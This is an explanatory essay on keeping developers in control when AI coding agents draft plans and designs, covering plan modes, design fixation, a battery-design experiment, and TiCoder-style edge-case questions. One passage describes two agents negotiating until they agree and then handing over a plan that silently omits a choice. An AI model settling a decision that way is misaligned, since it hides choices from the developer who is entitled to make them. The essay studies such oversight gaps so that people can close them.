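# Keeping humans in the loop when AI agents generate designs, counterexamples and edge cases

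## Design work shared between a person and an agent

Software developers now share much of their design work with AI agents. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to plan and act over many steps. It reads and edits files, runs tests and uses the results to decide what to do next. Design means the decisions about what a system should do and how its parts fit together, not the code that implements them. The developer is whoever directs the work and is responsible for the result, whether or not they are a programmer by trade. An agent can propose a design, look for inputs that break it and document it faster than a person can follow, so a developer may approve a design without understanding it.

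The usual remedy is to keep a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three older practices. In aviation the human was there to prevent harm, in autonomous weapons to authorise action, and in machine learning to give feedback the system could learn from. The user of an agent takes on all three jobs at once, while also trying to do their own work. Mitchell and her co-authors warn that an overseer's presence does not make the oversight reliable. Much depends on what the person does in the loop and what they know while doing it.

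### One round of the loop

A round begins when the developer states an intent, such as a feature or a rule. The agent proposes a design, and someone, often the agent, tests it against concrete cases. Some of these are edge cases, which are unusual or boundary inputs where people easily overlook the right behaviour or have never decided what it should be. A case that shows the design is wrong is a counterexample. The developer settles any questions the cases raise, the developer or the agent records the decisions, and the agent writes the code. The developer then reviews the result and usually wants something changed.

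Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, walk through such a round with a made-up user, Nikos, who is building a web application to manage a conference's papers. He wants to restrict who can see which details of a paper, and types that in as his goal. Aporia, the experimental coding assistant that the team built, responds with yes/no questions, five at a time. One is whether to hide reviewers' names from authors, with an argument for each answer and links to the relevant code. Nikos clicks yes. The question also reminds him that he wanted the hiding to run both ways, so he adds a comment that reviewers should not see authors' names either. His answer goes into an editable list of decisions, and Aporia writes tests for it, each of which pairs a request from some user with the response the server should send. Later it occurs to Nikos that administrators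 should see everything. Aporia never asked about that, and he adds the decision himself. When the list looks complete he has Aporia write the code and run the tests, and then he tries the application by hand with the list as a checklist. (The order of steps is looser than a diagram would suggest. In Aporia the test cases come after the decision.)

In the same paper's next hypothetical example, Nikos uses an ordinary planning agent. It returns a long prose plan with a line somewhere in it about hiding reviewers' identities from authors. The line is reasonable, so Nikos accepts the plan and chooses single-blind review without noticing that there was a choice. When 14 programmers tried both kinds of assistant, their understanding of the program matched the code more closely with Aporia, which is encouraging, though the sample is small.

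An agent can draft something at every step of the round. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, reports that in one afternoon an agent produced the initial architecture of a software project, including a database schema, checking tools and six written decision records. Each record contained an open question for him, which he answered from his phone using his own judgement. He also supplied a convention for recording the reasons for each choice, but he never specified an implementation.

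An agent can guess what the developer wants, and may guess well, but it cannot decide this for them. For example, conference software can either show reviewers who wrote a paper or hide it. Both versions work, and no amount of testing or reading the code will determine which is right, so the choice belongs to whoever runs the conference. People must also decide how much risk is acceptable, which tradeoffs are worth making and when the work is finished. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) notes that current systems accept underspecified prompts and fill the gaps with plausible-looking results. Someone reading the finished code cannot tell which choices the developer made and which the agent guessed.

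Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how people and agents split decisions in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and recorded whether the person or the agent made each one. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). The agent took an average of around ten actions per prompt.

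People generally decide what to build and the agent decides how, but the agent still made about 30% of the planning decisions. The count probably understates the kind of decisions that caused Nikos trouble, because a model can find little evidence in a transcript of a choice that neither party stated.

### In the loop, on the loop and outside it

*Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026), an article on the software writer Martin Fowler's site, divides the work into two loops to show where a person can take part. In the why loop, people turn an idea into working software, learn from using it and revise the idea. The how loop is the process of building the software, including its specifications (statements of what the system must do), tests and code. It contains smaller loops, the innermost of which generates and tests code.

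A developer outside the loop runs the why loop and leaves the entire how loop to agents. In this approach, commonly called "vibe coding", the developer describes the outcome, looks at what comes back, and asks again. It appeals to people because the outcome is what they wanted. But Morris argues that agents, too, work faster and go round in circles less when the code has a clean structure, so neglecting the internals wastes time and money.

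A developer in the loop decides whether to accept the code an agent produces, typically by inspecting every line. A person can sometimes fix in seconds what an agent keeps failing at. But agents write code faster than anyone can inspect it, so the developer becomes the bottleneck.

A developer on the loop works on the agent's harness, the specifications, quality checks and workflow instructions that govern how the agent builds things. Suppose an agent's code keeps writing customers' email addresses into a log. A developer in the loop would delete the offending lines or tell the agent to, while a developer on the loop would add a check that fails whenever an address reaches the log, so that the agent's next version avoids the problem without anyone having to inspect it.

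Morris favours working on the loop, and would eventually have agents propose improvements to the harness, with some applied automatically. Morris concedes that for routine work this may end up looking a lot like being outside the loop. This is a practitioner's argument with no measurements behind it, and it doesn't account for the fact that a harness can enforce only the decisions somebody thought to put there. Nikos would have had no check for double-blind review, because he had not thought to ask for it until the question came up.

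Policy writers apply the same terms to AI systems in general. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as approaches to oversight. The labels can therefore cover very different jobs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists seven such jobs, from setting a goal and approving a plan to investigating an incident afterwards, and notes that people have different information in each. For example, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a low-level command.

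### Comprehension and control

Control is the power to stop, change or undo what the agent does. Comprehension is the ability to explain what a system does and why, to predict its behaviour and to change it correctly. A person can have either without the other, though the two are easy to confuse.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for effective oversight of high-risk AI systems. The overseer needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks it, and so does someone whose stop button does not work. The overseer also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, to see that something is going wrong and which action would help. The last two conditions are self-control and fitting intentions, because a person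 whose attention has wandered, or who does not care about the risk, will not reduce it.

It is easy to give people a veto over an agent's work without ensuring that they understand it. This takes only an approval point, where the agent must stop until a person says yes or no. Several coding agents still ask the user to approve or deny a command when, as Lumbroso observes, the user has no realistic way to assess the consequences in the time available. Repetition makes this worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve prompt after prompt until they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

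A person can also understand an agent's action without having any control over it. A developer reading an agent's log may see exactly why the last command was a mistake, but only after it has deleted the data. In the terms of *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, if an agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the person has received a notification and has no control.

Requiring a developer to understand everything before approving anything would be too strict. Lumbroso also describes directing agents that built a whole mobile application on a platform he did not know. The agents gave him screenshots and the reasons for each choice, and he tested whether people could do what they needed to do in the application. He could verify the reasons that concerned the application's purpose. He could read and challenge the reasons that concerned its implementation, but someone else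 would have had to check them. He offers the episode only as an illustration, with no comparison case, and it should be read that way. Still, it seems right that a developer can leave a lot of code unread and keep control of the design, provided that the unread code contains no design decisions. The developer may have to read the code to find out whether it does.

Developers seem aware of the trade-off. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51% said they work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

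### Naur's argument that a program lives in its makers

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argues that it matters who understands a program, even if it works and its tests pass. He considers the main product of programming to be a theory that the programmers hold in their heads, and the program text and documentation to be secondary. He uses "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which someone who has a theory of something knows how to do it and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say which activity in the world each part of the text corresponds to and why each part is the way it is. They can also see how to change the program when someone wants it to do something new.

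His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Group A had written a good one, and group B set out to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B had the full annotated text, long written discussions of the design and group A's personal advice. Yet in several major cases it proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure and that ignored existing facilities the documentation discussed at length. Members of group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but a clutter of additions had made it useless.

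Naur thinks that better documents would not have helped. To fit a new demand into an old program, a programmer has to see that it resembles something the program already does. A person who understands Newton's mechanics recognises both a pendulum and a planet as cases of it, and Naur thinks nobody can write down the criteria for that kind of recognition, any more than for recognising a face. A programmer can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce the right behaviour, but only some of them agree with the theory, and a programmer who lacks the theory cannot tell which.

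Naur concludes that a program dies when the team that holds its theory dissolves, even if computers go on running it, and that rebuilding the theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". This goes further than his evidence, since the compiler story shows only that one set of documents failed one motivated group. He also makes the weaker claim that such a revival is costly and liable to produce a different theory from the original. Even if only the weaker claim is true, it is a problem when the maker is an agent.

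At the start of a session, an agent is in roughly the same position as group B. It has the text and the documents, but no group A to consult unless the developer can play that part. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) argues that, if Naur is right, the programmer has to build and carry the whole theory, because the underlying model does not change during a session and so cannot learn it. The paper builds on literate programming, which keeps prose and code together in the same files, and counters Naur with the view that well-written natural language can convey a program's theory very effectively. In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, Goedecke points out that agents' logs are full of hypotheses about how a system works and attempts to confirm or refute them, and he sees no good reason to deny that this is theory building. However, agents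 cannot keep the theory they build, so they start from nothing each time.

So only the developer could hold the theory from one session to the next, but people who build with agents tend to understand the resulting code less well than people who write it themselves. Goedecke accepts that this is true of his own work and does not think it a disaster. His theory is coarser than it was when he wrote every line, but it still gives him a basis for rejecting what his agents produce, which a developer without such a theory would mostly lack. He rejects about 80% of their output at a glance and about half of the rest after careful review.

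Storey saw an example of this in a course where student teams built software quickly. Simple changes to one team's software began to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. Storey calls this cognitive debt, the gap that builds up when a system changes faster than its developers' understanding of it. *Cognitive Tours* (2026) describes the end state, in which no one can confidently explain how the system works or predict what a change will do. Storey does not require any one person to hold the whole theory of the system, and writes that different people usually hold fragments of it.

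Naur would have found one result hard to explain. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) wrote a 926-word specification of a coding agent and had an existing agent build it. The new agent then correctly implemented the same specification from scratch. The short document was enough to produce a working program, and Monperrus concludes that the specification is what should be kept, since an agent can regenerate the code at any time. This is close to Naur's own advice that a new team should throw an orphaned program away and solve the problem afresh. But a specification may leave out why its author wanted these things and not others. In *Knowledge as Code* (2026), Monperrus argues that code is a better medium for knowledge than prose because a machine can check it, but grants that a machine cannot execute goals, values or the reasons behind a choice, so these go into comments, which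 no test checks.

Naur had large programs in mind, but even a single sentence can leave out some of what its author understands. In an invented example, a developer for an events site gives an agent this refund rule: "full refund if cancelled at least 24 hours before the start, otherwise half". The developer adds a one-line request, "Add this refund rule to the site."

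## How agents propose designs and plans

The request "Add this refund rule to the site" leaves most of the design open. An agent could display the rule on the ticket page or write code that calculates and pays each refund. Refunds could be paid automatically or only after staff confirm them. The same terms could apply across the site, or each organiser could set their own. An agent that goes straight to code makes all of these choices, and the developer may never learn that there were alternatives. Asking for a plan first gives the developer a chance to see them.

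### From a request to a plan

Before proposing anything, an agent reads the request, any instruction files that developers keep in the project for agents, and the code that looks relevant. For the refund rule, it might find the cancellation page, the code that deals with the payment company, and a settings page where organisers choose their ticket prices. The settings page is a reason to let organisers choose their refund terms too, but the code can't show whether the business wants that.

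Wang, Tong and colleagues argue in *DesignerlyLoop* (2025) that language models treat whatever a person types as a complete specification, whereas designers work out what they want as they go. They interviewed eight designers, one of whom described a model's proposals as "conclusions without derivations". Three of them also did a half-hour design task with GPT-4 and spent 40–60% of their time asking follow-up questions about why it had proposed what it did. The team then built a tool that shows the model's reasoning as a diagram, so designers can rearrange it and regenerate only the parts they disagree with. In a study with 20 designers, the tool improved the quality and creativity of the designs.

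Coding tools handle the problem more simply, by requiring approval between the proposal and the code. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent in Claude Code's plan mode reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan. It cannot edit the source code until the developer approves, except in some sessions where the developer has allowed it to bypass permission checks. The developer can approve the plan and let the agent work without routine prompts, approve it but check every edit, or send it back with comments. They can also edit the plan directly in a text editor. An optional setting lets the developer clear the planning conversation when approving the plan, in which case the plan needs to include anything the two settled in that conversation.

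Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, works in much the same way. In *Plan Mode*, the agent asks clarifying questions, researches the code and drafts a plan, which the developer can edit before clicking to build it. Smith, who announced the mode on the company's blog, describes the plan as a text file with file paths, code references and a to-do list. Smith says that most new features at Cursor now begin this way and that the code is significantly better as a result, though this is a company's account of its own product. When the agent builds the wrong thing, Cursor advises developers to undo the changes, make the plan more specific and run it again, which it says is often faster than correcting the agent with further prompts. This also leaves the developer with one document that records what they wanted.

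Developers usually have to switch the agent to planning mode themselves, although Cursor suggests it when a request contains words typical of complex tasks. Claude Code now normally starts in auto mode, where a second model screens the agent's actions in place of the developer. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the prompt explicitly relies on them. A developer who types the refund request into a fresh session will therefore probably get refund code that includes the agent's guesses.

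Each company describes a process that ends in a single plan. Cursor recommends making a plan when a feature has several valid approaches, but a developer who wants to compare those approaches has to ask for them.

### Who writes the plan

Experienced developers often don't leave the first draft to the agent. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 professional developers and surveyed another 99 between August and October 2025. All of them had at least three years' experience. The observed developers worked on their own tasks with their usual agents for 45 minutes while thinking aloud.

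Two of the 13 spent the session debugging. The other 11 were building something new, and all of them controlled the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a plan the agent had drafted, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it.

Two developers built plans of 70 and 71 steps with their agents, but neither ever ran more than six steps at once. The median across all 13 developers was 1.8 steps per prompt. One developer wrote out three steps for a new feature and then told the agent to do only the first. Working in small pieces lets the developer see each result before the agent builds on it. This matters more in longer plans, because an early wrong assumption may affect more of the later steps.

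A plan can also help a developer working outside their usual field. One such developer among the 13 let the agent draft the plan for a login system. They reviewed it using general engineering knowledge, checking that they could test each part together with the rest. They did not necessarily read the resulting code, but they watched what the agent did and refused some of the outside software it tried to install.

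The survey respondents trusted agents to follow plans much more than to make them. Of those who mentioned following a well-defined plan, 28 considered agents suitable and two did not. For high-level plans, such as a project's architecture, 13 considered agents suitable and 23 unsuitable. Twelve respondents said agents could not replace human expertise or decisions, and nobody said they could. Some of those who did plan with agents used them as sparring partners, and one developer whom Huang and colleagues observed had asked the agent to challenge his proposals.

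These numbers count only the people who happened to raise each subject, not all 99. The survey went to GitHub users who were active around AI projects, which makes the doubts about high-level planning more striking. Agents have improved a great deal since autumn 2025, however, and developers may well hand over more of the planning now. The study did not compare outcomes, so it does not show whether the eight who wrote their own plans produced better software than the others.

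### What goes into a plan

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with agents and had each draw a diagram of how they supervised the work. From this they derived a framework of seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing things by hand, and updating shared files such as project instructions. They then applied the framework to 102 Reddit threads, with 12,912 comments, from May to August 2026.

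They started from Sheridan's older model of how people supervise machines such as autopilots and industrial robots, in which the supervisor first makes a plan and then translates it into commands. With coding agents, the translation was often unnecessary because developers wrote the plan in ordinary language that the agent could act on directly. The same text therefore has to serve as both the developer's specification and the agent's first instruction.

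Developers put goals, requirements and success criteria into their plans. They also listed what the agent must not do, such as start certain features, rewrite certain code or touch certain files. One developer recommended a one-line definition of "done", such as a certain test passing with no changes outside a certain file. For the refund rule, a developer might write that refunds are automatic, all events have the same terms, the agent must not touch ticket prices, and the work is done when the refund tests pass.

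Other developers gave the agent something more concrete to start from, such as an example of the result they wanted, an architecture diagram or pseudocode (an outline of a program in informal code). One developer had the agent fill in pseudocode, which kept it to what they had asked for and ensured that they knew the design of their own codebase.

Even a careful plan has gaps. One participant told Park and colleagues that a plan cannot capture everything he intends and that the agent guesses some of the rest, which he can see only when he reviews the result. To find the gaps earlier, some developers have the agent interview them until it has no more questions before it writes anything. Others write the plan first and ask the agent to look for what they missed.

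Some developers use a second agent when planning. One gave two models similar prompts, let each take good ideas from the other's plan, had the better planner merge the plans, and had the other model check the result. Another had Claude write the plan and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, criticise it, and the two went back and forth until they agreed.

Disagreement between agents is useful because it often reveals a choice that the request left open. If one plan pays refunds automatically and the other waits for staff to confirm them, the developer can see that they need to choose. But if the agents carry on until they agree, they may make that choice themselves and hand over a plan that doesn't mention it. Agreement from the start is weak evidence too, since both agents may have made the same assumption.

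In the Reddit threads, developers credited good plans with two benefits. Planning gave them a clear understanding of how a feature should work before any code existed, and it let them leave agents running unwatched, for days in one account. The second benefit depends on the agent following the plan. These benefits are self-reported, and Park and colleagues chose the threads because they contained so much discussion of supervision. They leave it to future research to test whether more effort in planning reduces correction later.

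They also acknowledge that showing participants Sheridan's model before asking them to draw their diagrams may have anchored what people drew. A developer who reads an agent's plan before thinking about the design may be anchored in a similar way.

### Fixation in people

Design researchers use the term "fixation" for the tendency to stay near an idea one has already seen. Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, give the example of a team discussing green transport for a city. Somebody suggests electric buses, and the team spends an hour on variations with electric motors until an intern who arrived late asks about bicycles. The paper also summarises experiments by Jansson and Smith in which people who saw an example solution came up with about as many designs as people who did not, but their designs were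 more like the example. Fixation is therefore easy to miss if one only counts ideas.

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues tested how AI affects people's tendency to copy features from an example design. They asked 60 people with visual design experience to sketch as many chatbot characters as they could in 20 minutes. Everyone saw an example character with 14 distinctive features. A third worked unaided, a third could use Google's image search, and a third could use Midjourney, an AI image generator. Two raters who did not know the aims of the experiment counted how many of the 14 features appeared in each sketch.

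There was very strong statistical evidence that people with Midjourney copied more of the example than people who worked unaided. The evidence that they produced fewer sketches was much weaker (a 76% probability under the team's model), and the effect disappeared once the analysis allowed for time spent sketching. Interviews and sketches also showed what the paper calls fixation displacement, in which people moved away from the original example but became stuck on the AI's images.

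Image search increased copying almost as much as Midjourney did. The estimated effects were 0.27 for image search and 0.32 for Midjourney on the statistical model's scale, with wide, overlapping ranges. Much of the copying therefore seems to come from looking at examples while designing, whatever their source. The participants were mostly young, they were drawing cartoon characters, and the experiment dates from May 2023, so we shouldn't assume the effect would be the same size in software. I expect it to be in the same direction, since an agent's plan is a very detailed example that arrives before the developer has had to think of anything.

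### Fixation in agents

Language models fixate as well. *IDEAFix*, a framework for testing how models generate ideas, found that they kept converging on familiar solutions. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to the way a model produces text piece by piece, with everything it has written so far influencing what comes next. Once it has described one idea at length, the details make its later ideas more similar to that one.

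The tendency persists in a new session, even though that text is gone. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that separate sessions draw on the same learned distribution, so their proposals cluster even when the prompt's wording changes. A developer who opens five sessions may therefore get five versions of the same plan. *FocusGen* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which access to a language model improved individuals' creative output but made it more alike from person to person.

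*Supervising Ralph Wiggum* (Xu, Martelaro and McComb, 2026) tested whether agents could break this pattern on an engineering problem. The agent had to design a 400-volt battery pack from standard cylindrical cells, with as much capacity as possible and at least 50 ampere-hours (Ah). The pack also had to supply 48 amperes continuously without exceeding 60°C and fit into a box one metre square and 25 centimetres high. No person took part once the agent had started.

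The team compared three set-ups, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model:

- In the plain loop, the agent proposed a design, a program calculated its performance and checked it against the limits, and the agent tried again until it was confident that it could not meaningfully improve a valid design. (Programmers call this a Ralph Wiggum loop, after the character in *The Simpsons*.)
- The self-regulating agent also got a summary of its progress after each attempt. Its instructions were to set goals, identify what was holding the design back and try alternatives.
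- In the third set-up, a second agent read the progress summary, judged whether the design agent was improving or stalling, and suggested a strategy for the next attempt.

Each set-up had 30 runs of up to 30 attempts.

| Set-up | Runs with a valid design | Mean capacity | Median capacity | Range | Mean attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 29 of 30 | 72.07 Ah | 62.5 Ah | 50–135 Ah | 9.07 |
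| Self-regulating agent | 30 of 30 | 106.08 Ah | 100 Ah | 50–192.5 Ah | 9.10 |
| With a second agent | 30 of 30 | 141.17 Ah | 160 Ah | 50–187.5 Ah | 9.37 |

The second agent nearly doubled the plain loop's average capacity with hardly any more attempts. The differences in capacity between all three set-ups were statistically significant.

The physics of the problem shows where the plain loop went wrong. A designer can cool a pack that runs too hot by spacing the cells further apart or, less intuitively, by adding more cells. About 108 cells in series give 400 volts, and each string adds 2.5 Ah, so 20 strings in parallel reach the minimum of 50 Ah. The strings share the 48 amperes, so each cell carries 2.4 amperes. The heat in each cell is *I*²*R*, the square of its current times its resistance. With 40 strings, the current per cell halves, the heat per cell falls to a quarter, and the capacity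 doubles to 100 Ah. Wider spacing also cools the pack, but it takes up room that could have held more cells.

The plain agent favoured spacing, and none of its final designs had as many as 6,048 cells (about 140 Ah). Nine of the self-regulating agent's 30 designs had at least that many, and 20 of the 30 designs made with a second agent had more. This fits the idea that the plain agent settled on the intuitive solution and didn't move on, but Xu and colleagues claim only partial support for their hypothesis about fixation. The plain agent was also never explicitly told to try alternatives, so some of the improvement may come from that instruction alone. Xu and colleagues suspect that the second agent's comments may have served as a fresh reminder at each step, but they have not yet tested this. Even with a second agent, the worst run produced only the minimum capacity.

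### Getting away from the first plan

A developer can avoid fixating on an agent's plan by writing something down before reading it. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Timing Matters* with a writing task in which 60 people thought of arguments for a claim about health. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half had to come up with three ideas of their own first.

The participants who began alone came up with more ideas, and their ideas shared less wording with the model's. The difference in wording is partly due to the experiment's design, because that group had to write three ideas before seeing any of the model's output. Those who used the model from the start were less confident in their own creativity and gave themselves less credit for the result.

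Drafting first took longer, averaging about 12 minutes compared with under 10. For software, the extra time could be small, since a draft can be a few lines of pseudocode. Drafting first also has a benefit the experiment did not measure, which is that a developer who has already decided that staff should confirm refunds will notice if the agent's plan issues refunds automatically.

Developers can also ask the agent for several designs, but the request has to state how they should differ, because the agent's ideas otherwise tend to cluster. For instance, a developer could ask for "one design where refunds are automatic and one where staff confirm them". *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* describes a general version of this, in which the model lists short titles, revises them until they differ, and then writes out the ideas. Short titles leave less text to influence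 later ideas, and the paper reports that the method makes a model's ideas more diverse. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports a partial improvement from adding surprising or negative keywords to the prompt.

These methods make a model's ideas more varied, but this does not show that developers choose better between the resulting plans or understand their choice. The developer also has to know which difference to ask for. Nikos could not have asked for one plan with single-blind review and one with double-blind review, because he had overlooked that choice. Some design tools try to help by proposing the dimensions along which designs can differ. *FocusGen* mentions Luminate, which generates dimensions for the user to adjust, and DesignWeaver, which extracts them from design documents.

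The clearest result supports using a second agent as a critic, but it comes from only one battery problem with one model. That problem was also an unusually favorable test for a critic, because a program could score every design and everyone agreed that more capacity was better. On the events site, a critic could work out that paying refunds automatically would be faster and that having staff confirm them would catch more mistakes, but it would have to ask the developer which matters more.

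## Edge cases that ask the developer what was meant

If an agent asks "What do you mean by 24 hours before the start?", the developer will probably repeat the rule, because it seems clear to them. A concrete case is easier to answer. Suppose an event starts at 10:00 on a Sunday in March and the clocks go forward an hour overnight. Someone who paid £40 for a ticket cancels at 10:00 on the Saturday. The clock times are 24 hours apart, but only 23 hours will pass before the event starts. The agent can ask the developer whether this person should get back £40 or £20.

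A rule can leave open what should happen in an edge case that the developer has probably never thought about. The agent can't settle the question, but it can find the case and ask the developer what should happen. One way to find such cases is to write the program several times and look for inputs on which the versions give different outputs.

### How TiCoder finds a question

*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) describes TiCoder, a tool that uses edge cases to ask developers what they meant. In one example, a developer requests a function that checks whether some text contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore. Some programs that fit this description accept "aa_bb_cc", while others accept only two sequences, such as "aa_bb". TiCoder asks whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc", so the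 developer doesn't have to compare the programs.

For the refund rule, suppose a language model has written eight candidate programs that all fit the rule as stated. They differ in whether they count the 24 hours by elapsed time or by the clock on the wall, whether they refund the booking fee along with the ticket, and whether they use the old or the new start time when an organiser has moved an event. Two options for each of three choices make eight programs. TiCoder would then work like this:

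1. The model also writes a set of tests. Each test pairs an input with a result, such as "the £40 ticket cancelled on the Saturday gets £40 back".
2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and records which candidates pass.
3. It picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly, because either answer will then remove about half of them. The score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger one. A 4–4 split scores 1, a 7–1 split scores 1/7, and a test on which all candidates agree scores 0.
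4. It asks the developer whether the test is right. They can answer yes, no or "undefined", which is for inputs that make no sense, such as a negative number given to a square-root function.
5. After a yes, it discards every candidate that fails the test. After a no, it discards every candidate that passes. After "undefined", it discards nothing.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until it runs out of tests or reaches a limit on questions. It ranks the surviving candidates by how many of the model's tests they pass, and returns them with the tests that the developer approved.

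The ranking depends on the quality of the model's tests. The paper's underscore example has three programs, one of which is right, and three tests, two of which are wrong. The right program passes only one test, while one of the wrong programs passes all three, so TiCoder would rank that wrong program first without the developer's answers.

### TiCoder's results from 2022 to 2024

Lahiri and colleagues tested TiCoder with OpenAI's Codex model on MBPP and HumanEval, two collections of short Python problems. A script answered each question in place of a human developer by running the benchmark's hidden correct solution. After one question, the share of problems the model got right on its first suggestion rose by 22 percentage points on MBPP and 25 on HumanEval. After five questions, the gains were 38 and 54 points.

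Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, repeated the test with newer models. These are some of their results with yes/no questions:

| Model and benchmark | No questions | One question | Five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k, MBPP | 67.1% | 81.6% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4-32k, HumanEval | 60.7% | 76.1% | 79.5% |
| code-davinci-002, HumanEval | 30.5% | 51.7% | 74.4% |
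| CodeGen-6B, HumanEval | 11.4% | 15.3% | 29.6% |

With GPT-4, most of the benefit came from the first question. CodeGen-6B gained less because it seldom wrote a correct program, and the answers can only help choose among programs the model has already written.

With all of the benchmark's validation tests in its prompt, GPT-4 solved 70.4% of the HumanEval problems, less than it did with a single TiCoder question. A model can still write code that fails a test in its prompt, whereas TiCoder runs the test and discards the programs that fail.

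The same paper reports an experiment with 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. In each of three tasks, the participant had to find the one correct program among five. A model had written the four faulty programs, and the correct one came from the benchmark. Each participant did one task with each of three assistants:

- The first assistant simply showed all five programs, and participants succeeded 40% of the time.
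- The second asked whether two tests were right and removed the programs that conflicted with the answers. Participants succeeded 84% of the time.
- The third gave participants the input of each test and asked them to supply the result. They succeeded 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement on the first assistant.

Participants also reported less mental effort with both kinds of question, and answering the questions did not make the tasks significantly longer.

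One test shows why yes/no questions were easier. The task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0, and the list was 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer said 3. The advantage of yes/no questions depends on the proposed answer being right. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the assistant had proposed 3, some of the same people might have accepted that too.

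These results are now mostly of historical interest. The models are obsolete, the functions were a few lines long, and the questions were answered by a script that knew the correct solution and so never made a mistake. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), by one of TiCoder's creators, still lists getting beyond benchmark problems as an open challenge. But better models have not removed the need to ask. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could keep one of the 2s or remove both, and no model, however capable, can tell from the request alone which was meant.

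### How much a question reveals

TiCoder's score is a rule of thumb, but it agrees with a more general measure. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, value a question by how far its answer should narrow down the candidates. The unit is the bit, and an answer that halves the number of candidates provides one bit of information. The expected information from a question is its entropy:

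*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the remaining candidates that would produce the *i*-th answer. The formula assumes that every candidate is equally likely to be the one the developer wants, and that the developer answers correctly.

The clock-change case splits the eight candidates 4–4, so both shares are ½ and *H* is 1 bit. Now suppose that when someone cancels after the event has begun, seven candidates pay them half, because the rule says "otherwise half", and one pays nothing. The entropy is −(⅞ log₂ ⅞ + ⅛ log₂ ⅛), or about 0.54 bits. The developer's answer has a one in eight chance of identifying the program immediately, but otherwise it removes only one candidate.

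Three questions that each halve the candidates are enough to isolate one program out of eight. The clock-change question reduces eight candidates to four, a question about booking fees reduces four to two, and a question about an event that has moved leaves one. The three answers provide 3 bits in total, which is log₂ 8.

Weighting candidates by how likely the model thinks they are can work worse than treating them all as equally likely, even though equal likelihood is unrealistic. When Kobalczyk and colleagues had models play a guessing game about animals, the model's weights did significantly worse than equal weights because the candidates it rated most likely were often not what the other player had in mind. On coding problems, choosing questions by entropy produced more correct programs than letting the model ask questions freely. The advantage was smaller with more capable models, and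 the models they used are old.

A more serious problem is that entropy doesn't measure the harm a mistake would do. The question about late cancellations is worth only 0.54 bits, so a tool that maximises information would leave it until after the clock-change question. It might never ask it, because the three even splits single out one program without mentioning late cancellations. Under the formula's assumption, there is a seven in eight chance that this program lets people attend an event and then claim half their money back. Clock changes affect a few customers twice a year, whereas anyone could exploit the refund flaw every week. An agent should therefore consider the damage a wrong guess could do as well as how evenly a case splits the candidates.

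### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

A developer who answers three questions correctly gets the right one of the eight programs. But suppose each answer is only 90% reliable and the errors are independent. The chance that all three answers are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. More than a quarter of the time, the developer would end up with a program they didn't want, having apparently approved it case by case. (If the errors had a common cause, such as a misunderstanding about how the site stores times, all three answers would be right more often, up to 90% of the time, but the wrong answers would come together.)

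TiCoder cannot recover from a developer's wrong answer, because it discards every program that conflicts with that answer. Fakhoury and colleagues call this a critical risk and conclude that people must be able to skip a question. If an unsure developer can skip, the tool keeps all the candidate programs and can at least show them that the question is unresolved.

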